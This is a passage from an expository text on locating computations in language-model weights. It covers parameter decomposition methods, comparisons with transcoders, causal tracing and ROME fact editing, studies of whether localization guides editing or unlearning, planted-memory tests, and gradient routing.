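| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only A and B do well on both counts, but this result depends on the inputs. For (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two columns of W would be the better components. A decomposition therefore describes how a network works on a particular range of inputs.

### From gradients to ablations

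In January 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which turns the three requirements into penalties that gradient descent can reduce. One penalty is the squared difference between the sum of the components and the real parameters. Another is a smooth substitute for the rank of the components in use. For the third, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on a given input, runs the network with only the highest-scoring components, and penalises any difference from the original output. Because different computations can produce the same output, Braun and colleagues sometimes also trained the hidden activations to match those of the original network.

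They tested the method on three small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One compresses many input features into a narrower layer and reconstructs them, one computes more functions than it has units, and one spreads such functions over several layers. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all three with small errors. The last result is the most relevant to language models because it shows that the method can find a single component with weights in different layers.

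The method was impractical for larger networks because every component has as many parameters as the network itself. A thousand components for a model with 67 million parameters would take 67 billion numbers. Gradients are also an unreliable measure of how much a component matters to the output. When Clouseau had only the train in mind, the total was well above his output unit's threshold. A tiny change to the train component would not affect the output, so its gradient would be zero, but removing the component would switch the output off.

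*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, published later in 2025, addressed both problems. Its method builds components from rank-one pieces of individual weight matrices, called subcomponents. A rank-one piece of a 768-by-768 weight matrix takes 1,536 numbers to store, compared with 589,824 for the full matrix. The method also uses ablations instead of gradient estimates. A second network learns to predict which subcomponents the original network does not need on each input, and training checks the predictions by removing random amounts of those subcomponents. Researchers used this method on toy networks and on one layer of GPT-2 small, but not on a whole language model.

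Bushnaq and colleagues took that step in April 2026 with adversarial parameter decomposition, which also searches for the most damaging ablations. They write each weight matrix as

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ.

Subcomponent c multiplies the input by V_c to get a single number, its activation, and adds that number times U_c to the output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, because networks seem able to implement more mechanisms than they have dimensions. The difference between the matrix and the sum of its subcomponents is a remainder, which training keeps small and the method always treats as unnecessary to the network.

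### Removing unneeded parts in every combination

For each subcomponent at each token, the second network outputs a causal importance g between 0 and 1, where 1 means the model needs the subcomponent there and 0 means one should be able to remove any amount of it without changing the model's output. Training penalises high values of g, which pushes the method to minimise the number of subcomponents it marks as necessary.

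A masked reconstruction loss pushes the other way. The program multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) r,

where r is a number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, then m is 1 and the subcomponent stays whole. If g is 0, then m equals r, so any amount of the subcomponent may remain. The loss is the divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original model and those of the masked model. It is zero if they agree and grows as they move apart. (The particular measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.)

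Ideally, the loss should be small for every choice of r. The weight masks of the previous section had to pass an easier test, which removes everything outside the mask at once. Bushnaq and colleagues explain the difference with an example of two parts that cancel. Suppose a network's output on some input is 1, to which one part contributes 3, another contributes −3 and the rest contribute 1. Removing both parts leaves the output at 1, so under the easier test, both would count as unnecessary. But removing only the first gives −2 and removing only the second gives 4, so the stricter criterion correctly counts both as necessary.

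The criterion also excludes components that reproduce the output without being real parts of the network. Suppose a network has a single weight of 1, so it outputs whatever it receives. We could write this weight as 1 + 1 − 1 and claim that the first component handles positive inputs, the second handles negative inputs and the third is never needed. These components add up to the correct weight, and on every input a single component gives the right output. But the network has only one mechanism, which treats positive and negative inputs the same way. The criterion rejects the split because switching the second component back on for a positive input doubles the output.

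In the extreme case, someone could make up a separate component for every training example. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this would amount to a lookup table and could be done without looking inside the network. They also want explanations of single inputs to work together, so that if one set of components explains the response to one input and another set explains the response to a second, the two sets combined still give the right response to each input.

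No one can test every combination, since there are more than 10³⁰ ways to either keep or completely remove each of 100 unneeded subcomponents. Random choices of r cover typical cases but can miss the bad ones. Suppose half of the 100 subcomponents each add 0.1 to an output and the other half each subtract 0.1. Removing random amounts of them typically shifts the output by about 0.3, whereas removing only the ones that subtract shifts it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues found that after training with random ablations alone, other ablations could still make the output worse than random. They therefore added a search that adjusts r by gradient ascent to increase the loss, and trained the subcomponents to withstand both the random ablations and the ones the search found.

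Requiring complete resistance would be too strict, as the same 100 subcomponents show. In a network with more mechanisms than dimensions, idle mechanisms may each add a little noise to the output. The noise mostly cancels, but a search with complete freedom could keep only the noise that pushes in one direction. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate a decomposition with a search that must use the same r for a subcomponent throughout a batch of text, which forces it to find faults that recur across many inputs. They do not know how much resistance a decomposition needs.

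Their other addition addresses subcomponents that appeared to take part in two unrelated computations, one when their activation was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. The penalty on importance gives no reason to split such a subcomponent, because one that the model needs at four tokens gets the same penalty as two that it needs at two tokens each. They therefore added a penalty of s log₂(1 + s) for a subcomponent needed at s tokens. This comes to about 9.3 for the single subcomponent and 6.3 in total for the pair. Bushnaq and colleagues present this as a workable choice, and say that a general measure of a component's simplicity remains an open problem.

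### A four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they trained on ordinary text. They decomposed the 24 weight matrices inside its layers, but not the matrices that translate between tokens and vectors. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, and training used about 10,000 of them. On average, the model needed 205 at each token, about 2 percent of those in use.

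To see how much of the model this captures, they ran it with different subcomponents present. The loss in the table measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The last column shows what share of its original training the model needed to reach the same loss.

| What remains of the weights | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
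| Needed subcomponents and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Removing nearly everything raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which lowers the probability that the model typically gives the correct token by only about a fifth. But the model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after 12 percent of its training, since most of a model's training brings small improvements. The 205 subcomponents may therefore account for much of what the model does while leaving out a good deal of what it learned later.

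The search for damaging ablations gave a less favourable result. Although it removed only subcomponents that the method had classified as unneeded, the divergence from the original model grew quickly with the number of search steps.

| Steps of search | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

A model that guessed uniformly among all 50,277 possible tokens could not have a divergence above 10.8, so after 160 steps the ablated model was worse than uniform guessing. The strict claim that unneeded parts can be removed in any combination is therefore false for this decomposition. A researcher who removes a few parts for some other reason is unlikely to choose one of the combinations that do this much damage, so the importance values may still be good enough for ordinary experiments. Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater resistance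 to such combinations is achievable, partly because their search method is fairly primitive.

From the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list, the network that predicts the importance values has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Unlike that model, it also uses later tokens when it predicts the values for a given token. The method therefore gives a short list of the subcomponents needed at each token, but they are chosen by a larger network that nobody has interpreted. The subcomponents themselves are fixed, though, and researchers can remove them and observe the effects without using the larger network.

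### Functions that several attention heads share

Researchers have usually treated an attention head as the natural part of an attention layer. A head compares a query, computed from the current token, with a key from each earlier token, and their dot product decides how much attention the earlier token gets. If the query and key matrices are both sums of subcomponents, this attention score is a sum too, with one term for each pair of a query subcomponent q and a key subcomponent k:

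(x · V_q) (U_q · U_k) (V_k · y).

Here x is the current token's vector and y is the earlier token's. The full formula also includes a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. U_q and U_k have separate entries for each head, so one pair can direct attention in several heads at once.

In the second layer of the model, one head gives about 60 percent of its attention to the previous token. Other researchers have called such heads "previous token heads" and located that function in them. The decomposition instead assigns the function to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both of which also have substantial weights in other heads. The model needs them at 97 percent and almost 100 percent of tokens, respectively. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them.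 Removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect on average attention.

The same query subcomponent also works with a different key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, brackets and new lines. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. The query subcomponent supplies a nearly constant query, and the key subcomponent paired with it determines which tokens that query picks out. Finding the previous token is therefore the function of a particular query-key pair, not of the query subcomponent alone.

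Another query subcomponent activates strongly on most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but it mainly matters when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here", and usually not when the verb follows "she" or "they". This is because each term in the formula is a product, so a strong query has no effect without a matching key. The subcomponent's weights lie mainly in one head and partly in a second, so some functions are spread more widely than others. The pair that connects these verbs to "it" can also connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, and an accurate description of its role has to include that mistake.

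These subcomponents span attention heads, but each lies within a single weight matrix. Braun and colleagues had a larger component in mind for the fact that the sky is blue, one that might cross several layers. Bushnaq and colleagues can merge subcomponents that the model often needs at the same time, and one merged group responds to opening angle brackets in two different layers. But their procedure only compares importance at the same token, so it can miss mechanisms whose parts operate at different tokens, as attention often requires. The researchers rarely used the groups because they could usually interpret the subcomponents separately.

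### Six parts or a hundred and fifty

After the words "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents the model needs for this one prediction. They kept the subcomponents fixed and adjusted only their importance values.

With an ordinary mask, six subcomponents were enough to predict "her". They form two routes. One carries the information that a princess is female to the next token through the last layer's attention heads, and the other detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. The six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model did. This is already a reason to be suspicious, because an accurate account of how the model reaches its prediction should also reproduce its uncertainty.

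When a search could switch the other subcomponents partly back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents could produce the answer, but they did not include whatever normally stops the model from giving other answers. A set chosen to withstand the search had 150 subcomponents instead of 6, and the search could still lower the probability to 0.443.

A prompt that ends with an unclosed angle bracket shows how an ordinary mask can hide a necessary part. Removing certain attention outputs in the second layer of the original model cut the probability of a closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. But in a version stripped down to the relevant subcomponents, removing them left the probability at almost 1. Someone who tested only the stripped-down version would conclude that these outputs did not matter. Bushnaq and colleagues think that much of the research on masks has this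 weakness.

However, the small set of six did matter in the intact model, where removing just one of its subcomponents changed the most likely word from "her" to "his". Running the princess prompt with the six subcomponents found for "The prince lost his crown" also produced "his". This suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun by default and that the route from "princess" overrides it.

Bushnaq and colleagues interpret only the strongest routes in the set of 150 and do not claim to understand the rest. They trace these routes with gradients, which measure how strongly one subcomponent affects another on a particular prompt. These measurements cannot be used to compute the model's output, so they do not yet amount to an algorithm.

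### Comparison with transcoders

Researchers who want to follow a language model's computations often train a transcoder, a wider network that imitates one of the model's feed-forward layers while using only a few units on each input. A cross-layer transcoder is similar, but its units can contribute to several layers. The units are often easy to interpret, but they belong to the imitation, so even a perfect account of them would not explain which of the original model's parameters do what.

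Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feed-forward layers of their model with either transcoders or the subcomponents the model needed. For the same number of active parts, the subcomponents increased the loss less than the transcoders did. This held whether they counted active parts per matrix, active parts per layer or total parameters in use.

The comparison favoured the subcomponents because they had been trained to preserve the model's final output, which is what the loss measures, while the transcoders had been trained to reproduce the output of each layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave the methods matching objectives, the subcomponents' advantage disappeared. They report that transcoders did well mainly on the objective used to train them, whereas subcomponents did better when the test differed from the training. This advantage is real but smaller than the first comparison suggested.

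The methods differed more clearly when given extra capacity. Transcoders with 32,000 units used roughly eight times as many as those with 4,000, partly by splitting broad units into narrower ones. A decomposition given four times the usual number of subcomponents used no more of them. The stricter criterion should have this effect, because a needless split, such as writing the single weight as 1 + 1 − 1, gives the wrong result as soon as one of the extra pieces is switched on.

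Bushnaq and colleagues also measured how easy the parts were to interpret. They showed a language model several passages on which a part was active and one on which it was not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. Subcomponents did about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than transcoders trained on the final output, but only after the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. This was reasonable because ignoring those values hardly changed the model's loss. The test does not check what a part does once it is active.

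### Rewriting one part by hand

If a subcomponent has a known role, researchers should be able to change that role by changing its weights. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They changed the weights of one of the six to try to make the model turn every emoticon into a surprised face, ":o".

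They left V, which determines when the subcomponent is active, as it was. They replaced U, which determines its effect, with a vector that makes the letter "o" more likely:

W′ = W − (U + α u/‖u‖) Vᵀ.

In this formula, u is the model's output direction for "o" and α sets the strength of the edit. The new vector has a minus sign because this subcomponent's activation is negative on emoticons, so the two signs cancel.

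The edit raised the probability of "o" in the right places, but it also changed other predictions. To judge these side effects, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with low-rank adaptation, a common method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. They trained the addition to make the model predict "o" after the start of an emoticon and to leave nearby predictions unchanged. With only 10 examples, it changed predictions in the surrounding text less than the hand edit did, but changed predictions elsewhere more. With 947 examples, it changed both less than the hand edit did.

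The hand edit had an advantage on only one of the two measures, and only when examples were scarce. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge picking a favourable task, in which a few subcomponents seemed to handle only emoticons. The edit is good evidence that V picks out emoticons, but it is little evidence of what the subcomponent originally did with them, because the researchers overwrote that part.

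### Larger models with weaker requirements

A model with 67 million parameters is tiny by current standards. In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, described a method for larger ones, activation-supported parameter decomposition. It also uses rank-one components, but trains them to reproduce the output y of the weight matrix under study instead of the output of the whole model. It minimises

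‖y − Σ_c g_c (V_c · x) U_c‖²,

where x is the input to the matrix and g_c is 1 if component c is on and 0 if it is off. The training signal therefore doesn't have to pass through all the later layers.

The numbers that switch the components on and off must also be enough to reconstruct the model's activations near the matrix. This second condition pairs each component with a feature of those activations, so researchers can tell from the feature when the component is in use.

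Cao and colleagues applied the method to one weight matrix in each of three models. The largest model, Qwen-3-8B, has about 8 billion parameters. They trained 36,864 components for one of its attention output matrices, with an average of 32 active at a time. For comparison, they trained a version of a transcoder and an adversarial decomposition on the same matrix.

They tested the components in two ways. First, they used the same odd-passage-out test as before. Second, they picked a feature of the matrix's output and subtracted from the real weights the components that seemed to affect it most. They divided the change in that feature by the change in the other features to get a localisation score. The last column compares this score with the score from subtracting random components.

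| Method on Qwen-3-8B | Odd passage found | Localisation score | Relative to random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-supported | 57% | 0.053 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder version | 60% | 0.050 | 2.5 |
| Adversarial | 22% | 0.020 | 0.9 |

The activation-supported components and the transcoder units have almost the same localisation score. Their values in the last column differ so much mainly because random removal was much less precise with the activation-supported components. The results therefore show that both methods allow fairly selective edits, but not that one is nearly three times better than the other.

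Adversarial decomposition's poor results are harder to interpret. Cao and colleagues ran the method themselves and used the same sparsity setting for all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues describe this setting as one of those that most need tuning for each new model. Cao and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they adjusted the setting automatically, but nobody has yet shown that adversarial decomposition works on a model of this size.

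Activation-supported decomposition can be applied to larger models partly because it doesn't require the components to add up to the original weights, or the unneeded ones to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried adding these requirements to the other methods, but the effects on the methods' scores were mixed or negative, so they left the requirements out. They also show that, without these requirements, a transcoder counts as a special case of parameter decomposition, even though its units need not be parts of the original weights.

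Their scores only partly make up for the missing requirements. Suppose again that a single weight of 1 is divided into two invented components, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. Each would reproduce the output perfectly whenever it was on, and a negative example would be easy to spot among positive ones. But subtracting either component from the real weight would leave 0 and remove the response to every input. The editing test can therefore detect an invented division that the odd-passage test would miss, so the editing results are stronger evidence that these components correspond to something in the weights.

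Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 weight matrices in the layers of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components. They studied how the model continues a sentence like "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", where the answer is "Anna", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier research had found the attention heads involved. The decomposition revealed connections between components inside those heads. One component responds to repeated names and contributes to a later head that steers the model away from them. Subtracting one query component and one key component from the later head's weights greatly weakened its attention to the repeated name.

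Knowing the circuit beforehand made these components easier to recognise, much as knowing the families he had invented helped Hinton interpret his hidden units. But the components did not match the circuit completely. One responded to the token after any name, although the task requires the token after a particular name, and Cao and colleagues only partly understand several others that behave alike.

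## Whether finding a location lets one change the behaviour

Cao and colleagues weakened a head's attention to a repeated name by subtracting two components from its weights. Subtraction only removes something the weights already contained, while most ways of editing a language model add something new. An addition can change the model's answer even when it is made in a place that had no part in producing the original answer. A successful edit of this kind therefore does not by itself show that researchers have found the right place, though they often treat it as evidence that they have.

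Suppose a model computes the Space Needle's city in three steps. When the name appears, the first layer adds 3 to the model's vector in the direction for Seattle. The second layer adds nothing. A reading step then outputs the city with the largest value. An editor can make the model output "Paris" by changing any of the three steps.

| Edit | Answer for the Space Needle | Answer for other Seattle landmarks | Seattle still in the Space Needle's vector? |
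|---|---|---|---|
| First layer adds 3 to Paris instead | Paris | Seattle | No |
| Second layer adds 5 to Paris for this name | Paris | Seattle | Yes |
| Reading step swaps Seattle and Paris | Paris | Paris | Yes |

The model stores the fact in the first layer and reads it out in the last step, but changing any of the three steps can alter the answer. We can't tell these edits apart if we only ask where the Space Needle is, but they differ when we ask about other landmarks, or when another reading step, perhaps one for multiple-choice questions, still extracts Seattle from the vector.

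### Restoring one state at a time

Causal tracing is a method of finding the activations that matter when a model recalls a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the program saves all the activations.
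2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "The Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restoration run, the program corrupts the name again but puts back one saved state, at one token and one layer. The model then computes everything after that point as usual.

Let P be the probability of the right answer in the clean run, P* its probability in the corrupted run, and P*(h) its probability when the program restores state h. Then

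total effect = P − P* and indirect effect of h = P*(h) − P*.

If noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring one state raises it to 0.5, the total effect is 0.8 and that state's indirect effect is 0.4.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at layer 15 of the subject's last token (such as the end of "Needle") brought back 8.7 points. States at the end of the prompt also mattered, as expected, since the model answers right after them. Restoring only the contribution of feed-forward layers at the subject's last token brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring only that of attention layers brought back 1.6.

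Meng and colleagues also checked whether the restored states work through later feed-forward layers. They restored a clean state but kept the feed-forward layers at that token fixed at their corrupted outputs. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers mostly kept theirs. Fixing the attention layers instead did not produce this pattern. They inferred that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model look up facts about a subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

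If restoring a layer's output brings back the right answer, that is good evidence that the information passes through that layer, but it doesn't settle whether the layer's weights store the fact. Suppose the first layer turns "Space Needle" into "in Washington State's largest city", and the second turns "Washington State's largest city" into "Seattle" for any subject. Restoring the second layer's output would bring back the right answer, even though that layer's weights contain nothing about the Space Needle.

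### Writing a new fact into one matrix

To test their account, Meng and colleagues changed the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats the second weight matrix W of a feed-forward layer as a memory. The activations that enter the matrix are a key k, and the vector it adds to the token is a value v. To make a chosen key k* produce a new value v*, the method sets

W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

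The researchers estimated the matrix C, which is the sum of kkᵀ over many keys, from Wikipedia text. It records which directions the layer's keys use most. The addition to W has rank one.

If C were the identity matrix, this would be the delta rule with a learning rate just large enough to correct the error in one step, and it would change the output for every key that overlaps with k*. Including C shifts these changes to keys the layer seldom uses. Suppose a layer uses the key (1, 0) nine times as often as (0, 1), so C is [[9, 0], [0, 1]], and an editor wants to change the value for (1, 1).

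| Key | Share of the correction it receives without C | With C |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the one to edit | 100% | 100% |
| (1, 0), common | 50% | 10% |
| (0, 1), rare | 50% | 90% |

The rare key suffers more, but the total squared disturbance, weighted by how often the layer uses each key, falls from 2.5 to 0.9.

Meng and colleagues compute k* by averaging the activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random openings. To find v*, they use gradient descent to search for an output of this layer that makes the whole model give the new answer. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "[subject] is a". Because the search accounts for what the later layers do, it can find a value strong enough to outweigh the rest of the model's contribution to the old answer.

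They tested the edits on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements they had compiled for the purpose. The table gives results for 7,500 of these in GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the model gave the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one. The last shows how often it still gave the true answer a higher probability for similar subjects that the edit should not have affected.

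| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

So one can change a single association with little effect on its neighbours, even in a network whose facts share weights. Ramsey and colleagues saw no way to pick out the part of such a network that stores a single association. But ROME changes something narrower than an ordinary belief. After an edit to "The Space Needle is in Seattle", a second edit is needed to change "Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle".

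Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at each layer and token. It worked best in middle layers at the subject's last token, which is roughly the location tracing had identified. The edits generalised best to paraphrases at the 18th layer. They concluded from this agreement that they understood where and how the model stores facts. But they also conjectured that any middle feed-forward layer could store any fact equally well. If so, an edit at layer 18 could succeed even if the original fact was stored in layer 12.

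### Edits that ignore the trace

The agreement between tracing and editing held for averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether it also held for individual facts. They used GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts from CounterFact that the model completed correctly. ROME usually edits layer 6 of this model, but tracing pointed to layers 1–3 or 16–20 for many of the facts.

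For each fact, they applied ROME at nine different layers. They measured success by how far the edit raised the probability of the false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before).

Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit, because edits to a fact generally worked no better at layers with a larger tracing effect for that fact. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6, at −0.13, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

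The result is less decisive than those two percentages suggest. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from the last layer, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they measured success on paraphrases and similar subjects, used GPT-2 XL, or replaced tracing with a method that sets activations to zero.

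They also considered that tracing might help with a different kind of edit, because tracing restores a true answer after noise is added, whereas ROME makes the model give a false answer to a normal prompt. So they tried four more editing problems, illustrated with a prompt about where the Autonomous University of Madrid is.

| Editing problem | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
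| Error injection (the original problem) | Normal | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Make the corrupted run's answer more likely |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | With added noise | Make "Spain" more likely |

For each problem they compared ROME, a version of ROME that spreads the edit over several layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. On average, the choice of layer now explained only 58.5 percent of the variation in success, which left far more for the tracing results to explain. Including those results still explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. The relationship was clearest when they used fine-tuning for fact forcing, the problem most like tracing, but even there the tracing results added only about 3 points.

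### What the missing relationship means

One could conclude that tracing does not find where a model stores a fact, because it measures the effect of restoring a state, and a layer can pass on or transform information retrieved by another layer. Hase and colleagues also restored five neighbouring layers at a time, which makes the location less precise.

They prefer another explanation, that tracing correctly locates the information but editing does not require knowing the location. An edit at one layer can override what the model adds at five or ten others. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some happen to. They admit that this would be surprising, because earlier work found that arbitrarily rearranging a transformer's layers does great damage. Meng and colleagues, however, had cited a finding that layers can be exchanged with little effect. Both findings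 could hold if middle layers are interchangeable only with their neighbours.

The two explanations can both be true, and we can't decide between them by successfully changing an answer. Even fact erasure can work without deleting what the model stored. In the three-step example, the second layer could cancel the answer by adding −3 to Seattle while the first layer still held the fact.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested what remains after an edit. They separate methods that choose parts by their effect on the output, such as causal tracing, from methods that look for the step where the model retrieves a fact. They expected that the first kind would mostly select parts that extract an answer and format it, so editing those parts would leave the fact available to other parts.

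They worked with three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup step, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, and chose the feed-forward layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. For CounterFact, whose answers do not fall into a few categories, they first found the parts that affect the output directly, then the feed-forward layers that act through those parts. In both cases, they fine-tuned only the chosen parts, and kept the number of parameters the same across the tracing, lookup and random selections.

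In one task, the models were taught wrong sports for 16 or 64 athletes and then tested with multiple-choice questions. Editing the lookup layers produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than editing parts chosen by the other methods. The advantage was much smaller when the edit changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player to golf.

The researchers also retrained the edited models on the correct sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63 percent of the supposedly forgotten information when tracing had been used to choose which parts to edit, compared with about 20 percent when the lookup layers were edited. Learning one athlete's sport gives a model almost no help in predicting another's, so recovery on the other athletes is good evidence that knowledge survived the edit. But only this task supports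 the comparison. When the edit changed a whole sport, the models could recover by learning a general rule, and on CounterFact they recovered little whichever parts were edited.

Probes gave similar results. A probe could still read the original sport from early layers almost perfectly after edits to parts chosen by tracing, but it did much worse after edits to the lookup layers. This is weaker evidence than the other two tests gave, because Guo and colleagues had already used probes to choose the lookup layers.

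These results limit the conclusion one can draw from Hase and colleagues without contradicting their data. Guo and colleagues agree that parts chosen by causal tracing are often no better as targets than the whole model. But their experiments also show that the choice of parts can matter a good deal when the aim is to remove a fact, even when edits in many different places can change the answer to one prompt.

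The location of a behaviour may also change while the editor is training the model. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) compares methods that fix the location in advance with one it calls future mechanistic localisation, and reports that the latter gives better and more stable results. This fits the evidence from catastrophic interference that further training can make a localisation claim out of date.

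### Looking for text planted in known weights

Nobody knows which weights in an ordinary model store a given fact, so one can't check directly whether a method found the right ones. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, solved this problem by choosing the weights themselves.

They took 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and used models trained on older text. For each sentence, they started with a fresh copy of a model, picked a small random set of weight vectors in its feed-forward layers, and trained only those vectors until the model could reproduce the sentence. Each vector carries the output of one unit, so finding the unit finds the vector. A localisation method then selected a fixed percentage of the units in every layer, and its score was the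 share of the units with trained vectors that it found. Selecting 1 percent of the units at random would find about 1 percent of those with trained vectors.

A second test used text that a model had memorised in its original training. Since the true location of this text in the model was unknown, Chang and colleagues switched off the units that each method identified. They then checked how much of the target text the model forgot and whether it could still recite other memorised texts.

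Chang and colleagues planted text in GPT-2, GPT-2 XL and two larger models from the Pythia family. Two tests ranked the five localisation methods in the same order. The best was Hard Concrete, which learns a mask over the units. Switching off the 0.5 percent of units it chose in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters made the model forget 57.7 percent of the target tokens on average. However, every method also selected units that the model needed for other memorised texts.

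The matching order suggests that planted text is useful for choosing between methods, but it does not show that a method finds ordinary memories as reliably as planted ones. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) compares attempts to remove artificial "canary" sequences with attempts to remove natural text that a model had memorised through repetition. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as activations grow from a baseline to their actual values, was highly effective on the canaries but less so on the natural text. The paper suggests that a model may store natural text in much the same mechanisms as its general abilities.

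One would expect this if planting a memory makes it unusually separate. Chang and colleagues froze every weight outside the chosen set, so only that set could change to learn the new sentence. Normal training doesn't limit where a memory is stored in this way. Even a planted sentence depends partly on the frozen weights, such as those the model uses for grammar. The known answer is therefore the set of weights that changed, which may be only part of what the model uses to recite the sentence.

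ROME edits also leave a distinctive pattern in the weights. Each edit has rank one, so it adds a multiple of the same row to every row of the weight matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how this pattern may reveal which layer an edit changed. There is no obvious reason to expect such a clear pattern from a fact that a model learned gradually, along with millions of others.

When the correct location is unknown, researchers can check whether different methods agree. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) studied paragraphs that one model had memorised, using gradients, changes to the prompt and transplanted activations, and found that the three methods identified similar components. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a benchmark by Ju and Zhang that scores fact-locating methods on consistency,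 relevance and unbiasedness. Agreement is some evidence that a location is right, but methods with the same bias could agree on the wrong one.

### Confining a skill during training

Instead of searching for a skill after training, developers can try to decide in advance which weights will learn it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by blocking some of the gradients during backpropagation. In the simplest version, a training example x changes parameter i by

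Δθᵢ = −η mᵢ(x) ∂L/∂θᵢ,

where L is the error and η the learning rate. The mask mᵢ(x) is 1 if the parameter may learn from this example and 0 if it may not. The model still uses all its parameters to produce the output.

Suppose two weights, u and v, start at 0, and a skill requires their sum to be 1. Ordinary training raises each to 0.5, so deleting u leaves half the skill. If every example of the skill instead has a label that limits its gradient update to u, training ends with u = 1 and v = 0, and deleting u removes the whole skill.

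Labels are often incomplete, however. If half the examples are labelled and the unlabelled half update both weights, an even mix of the two leaves u at 2/3 and v at 1/3. If the labelled examples all come first, u reaches 1 before the unlabelled ones arrive. The unlabelled examples then produce no error, so v stays at 0. So a skill can stay in the chosen weights even when some of its examples could have changed other weights, but how much of it stays there depends on the training.

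Cloud and colleagues think something like this happens in real networks, and call it absorption. They trained a 303-million-parameter language model while routing one token, "California", to a single number in the model's vectors in layers 6 to 18. Afterwards, the tokens most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", though they had routed only "California". Raising the number made the model write about California.

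In an earlier demonstration with handwritten digits, they trained a network to compress each image into 32 numbers, routing the digits 0–4 to half of those numbers and 5–9 to the other half. New decoders trained on the second half alone could reconstruct 5–9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Training on different digits would not have produced this split by itself, because a network trained on only one group could also encode the other well.

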